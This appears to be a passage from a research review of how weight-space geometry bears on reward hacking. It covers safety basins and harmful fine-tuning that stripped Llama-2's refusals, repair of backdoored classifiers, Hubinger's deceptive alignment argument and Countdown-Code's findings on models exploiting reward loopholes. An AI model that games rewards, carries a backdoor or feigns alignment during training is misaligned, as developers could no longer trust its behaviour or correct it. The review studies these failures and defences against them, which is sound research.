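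The second premise matters more in practice, and it tends to hold, with exceptions. Model soups depend on it. So does *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which mixes the weights of the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of a model and cites linear mode connectivity to explain why the mixtures work. Zheng and colleagues' flat lines are also consistent with it. The clusters of BERT fine-tunes and the mixed results on merging models trained by reinforcement learning count against it. Each of these studies measures loss or accuracy on a chosen task. Two fine-tunes can share a linear basin on general text and still have a barrier between them on the reward that contains the loophole.

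In the experiments described here, both models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model by design. This shared starting point becomes less helpful as fine-tuning gets longer, because the shared part of training then matters less. A loophole could also enter before reinforcement learning begins, through cheating examples in the supervised data, in which case the two models diverge earlier.

For many real pairs of intended and loophole solutions, there is probably no loss barrier between the two, but that alone does not mean training will move the model to the loophole. If both solutions score equally and the path between them is flat, the score gives no gradient along it. Any movement then depends on weight decay, noise or the KL penalty, and the KL penalty favors whatever the reference model already did. If the loophole scores better, training pushes the model toward it, and how soon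 the model shifts depends on how often it already tries the loophole. The lack of a barrier also helps the developer, because nothing blocks the path back to the intended solution.

### Safety basins

Some measurements seem to show a sharp boundary around good behavior. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four open chat models and counted how often each changed model complied with harmful requests. Near the original weights the models stayed about as safe as before, but beyond a certain distance their safety dropped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the "safety basin" and found one in all four models. The models' scores on knowledge tests instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually.

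*AsFT* (2025) defines the safety basin as the set of all weight changes, within fixed limits along two random directions, that keep the attack success rate below a threshold. This is a fourth meaning of "basin", besides the linear basin, the connected region and the basin of attraction. The height of this basin is the attack success rate, which was not part of any training objective in these experiments, so the basin's edge does not affect training.

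Fine-tuning can easily move a model out of the safety basin. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. After training on 100, it complied with 95.4%. Peng and colleagues saved the weights after each pass through the 100 examples and projected them onto the line from the original model to the final one. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin.

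Random directions are a poor guide to what training will do. Peng and colleagues note that two random directions in n dimensions have an average cosine similarity of about √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights, so a few random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one that fine-tuning takes. Their summary score for the size of the basin did rank two models correctly. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, and after the same harmful training on 10 examples, Llama-2 complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. But this difference was small compared with the damage to both models.

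Later work uses the same score to compare defenses. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model in several ways and reports a score of 56.1 for its own method, well above the alternatives. This supports the claim that the repaired model tolerates random changes better. Testing whether it also resists further harmful training would require a separate experiment.

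The line from the pretrained Llama-2 model to its chat version is more relevant to the two arguments, because training produced both endpoints. Peng and colleagues found that the region near the chat model was as safe as the model itself. They counted any response containing certain key phrases as a refusal. This gave false refusals at the pretrained end, where the model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. They did not measure either model's training loss along the line.

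### Repairing a backdoored network

An early test of whether a network can get from a loophole solution back to the intended one used backdoored image classifiers. A backdoored network behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then outputs the class that an attacker chose. Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained two such networks on CIFAR-10, after adding a trigger to 10% of the training images and changing their labels. The networks had error rates of 15% and 13% on clean images, compared with 12% for untampered networks, and the attack succeeded on at least 98% of images with the trigger.

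The researchers then trained a Bezier curve between the two networks using only a small set of clean images. The attack stopped working a short distance from either end of the curve. The table compares a network near one end with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack's success rate. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

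| Dataset and number of clean images | Network on the curve | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and the curve removed the backdoor equally well, but the curve gave higher accuracy. On SVHN their accuracy was often similar, but fine-tuning left much of the backdoor in place when there were few clean images. Random changes to the weights did not help. On CIFAR-10 they cut accuracy to below 25% while the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The method also works with a single backdoored network, by connecting it to a copy fine-tuned on clean images.

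Backdoored and repaired networks belong to one connected region of low loss on clean images, so a developer can move a network out of the backdoored part while staying in that region. They don't share a low-loss region on the poisoned data, because a network that ignores the trigger gets the poisoned images, 10% of that dataset, wrong according to their labels. Continued training on the poisoned data would therefore pull the repaired network back toward the backdoor. Similarly, a network that someone has moved away from a loophole would be pulled back if the next round of training still rewards the loophole.

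Zheng and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models without training a curve. They subtract the strict model's weights from the loose model's and move the strict model further in the opposite direction. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the new model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, and 1.30 times as fast on those where the strict model's program took more than a second. The new model also gave more wrong answers. The method needs two models that differ in only one respect, one of them trained with a strict reward. A developer who has a reward free of loopholes may have less need of the repair.

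### Path dependence

Both arguments assume something about how much the path of training matters. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two possibilities. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run learns first, while under low path dependence they all converge on essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger is concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that its own aims survive training. Such a model behaves the same in training as a truly aligned one, so the two score equally, and the biases of the training process must determine which one results.

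Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is that BERT fine-tunes generalized differently after receiving the same data, and that some reinforcement learning runs succeed or fail depending on the random seed. For low path dependence, he cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with random sampling. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible, along with a range of cases between them.

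His evidence for low path dependence looks weaker for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because the grokking networks and Mingard and colleagues' networks all began from random weights. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for his view, because they varied the learning rate schedule of a real fine-tune and the broad behavior hardly changed. In the same paper, the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how badly it answered that question afterwards. Both results suggest that the starting model and the data matter more than the details of the run.

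Path dependence is a separate question from whether loss barriers divide the solutions. Training could be highly path-dependent even in a single connected region, if runs stop wherever they first reach low loss, and it could have low path dependence despite separate basins, if nearly every run ends up in the same one. In Hubinger's picture of low path dependence, training can reach the whole set of minimal-loss solutions and picks out the simplest. This assumes that the set is connected and that training can move across it. The second assumption is much harder to show.

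In the high path dependence case, he compares kinds of model by how many steps it takes to reach each one and how much each step improves performance. In the hard-coding example, the improvement per step matters more than any loss barrier, because the first steps towards the loophole barely reduce the loss.

Developers can influence that first part of the route. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that first learn from example solutions and then train by reinforcement learning on a reward with a loophole. When the researchers removed cheating solutions from the examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though using the loophole was still rewarded. The true reward settled at about 0.78. Filtering requires a reliable way to recognize cheating, but it only has to be done once, on a fixed set of examples.

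The same paper's alternative to filtering is a penalty applied whenever a check detects cheating during reinforcement learning, which lowers the reward for using the loophole. The true reward also kept improving under the penalty, and the effect carried over to other tasks. Increasing the penalty cut a 7-billion-weight model's cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Unlike filtering, the penalty requires running the check throughout training.
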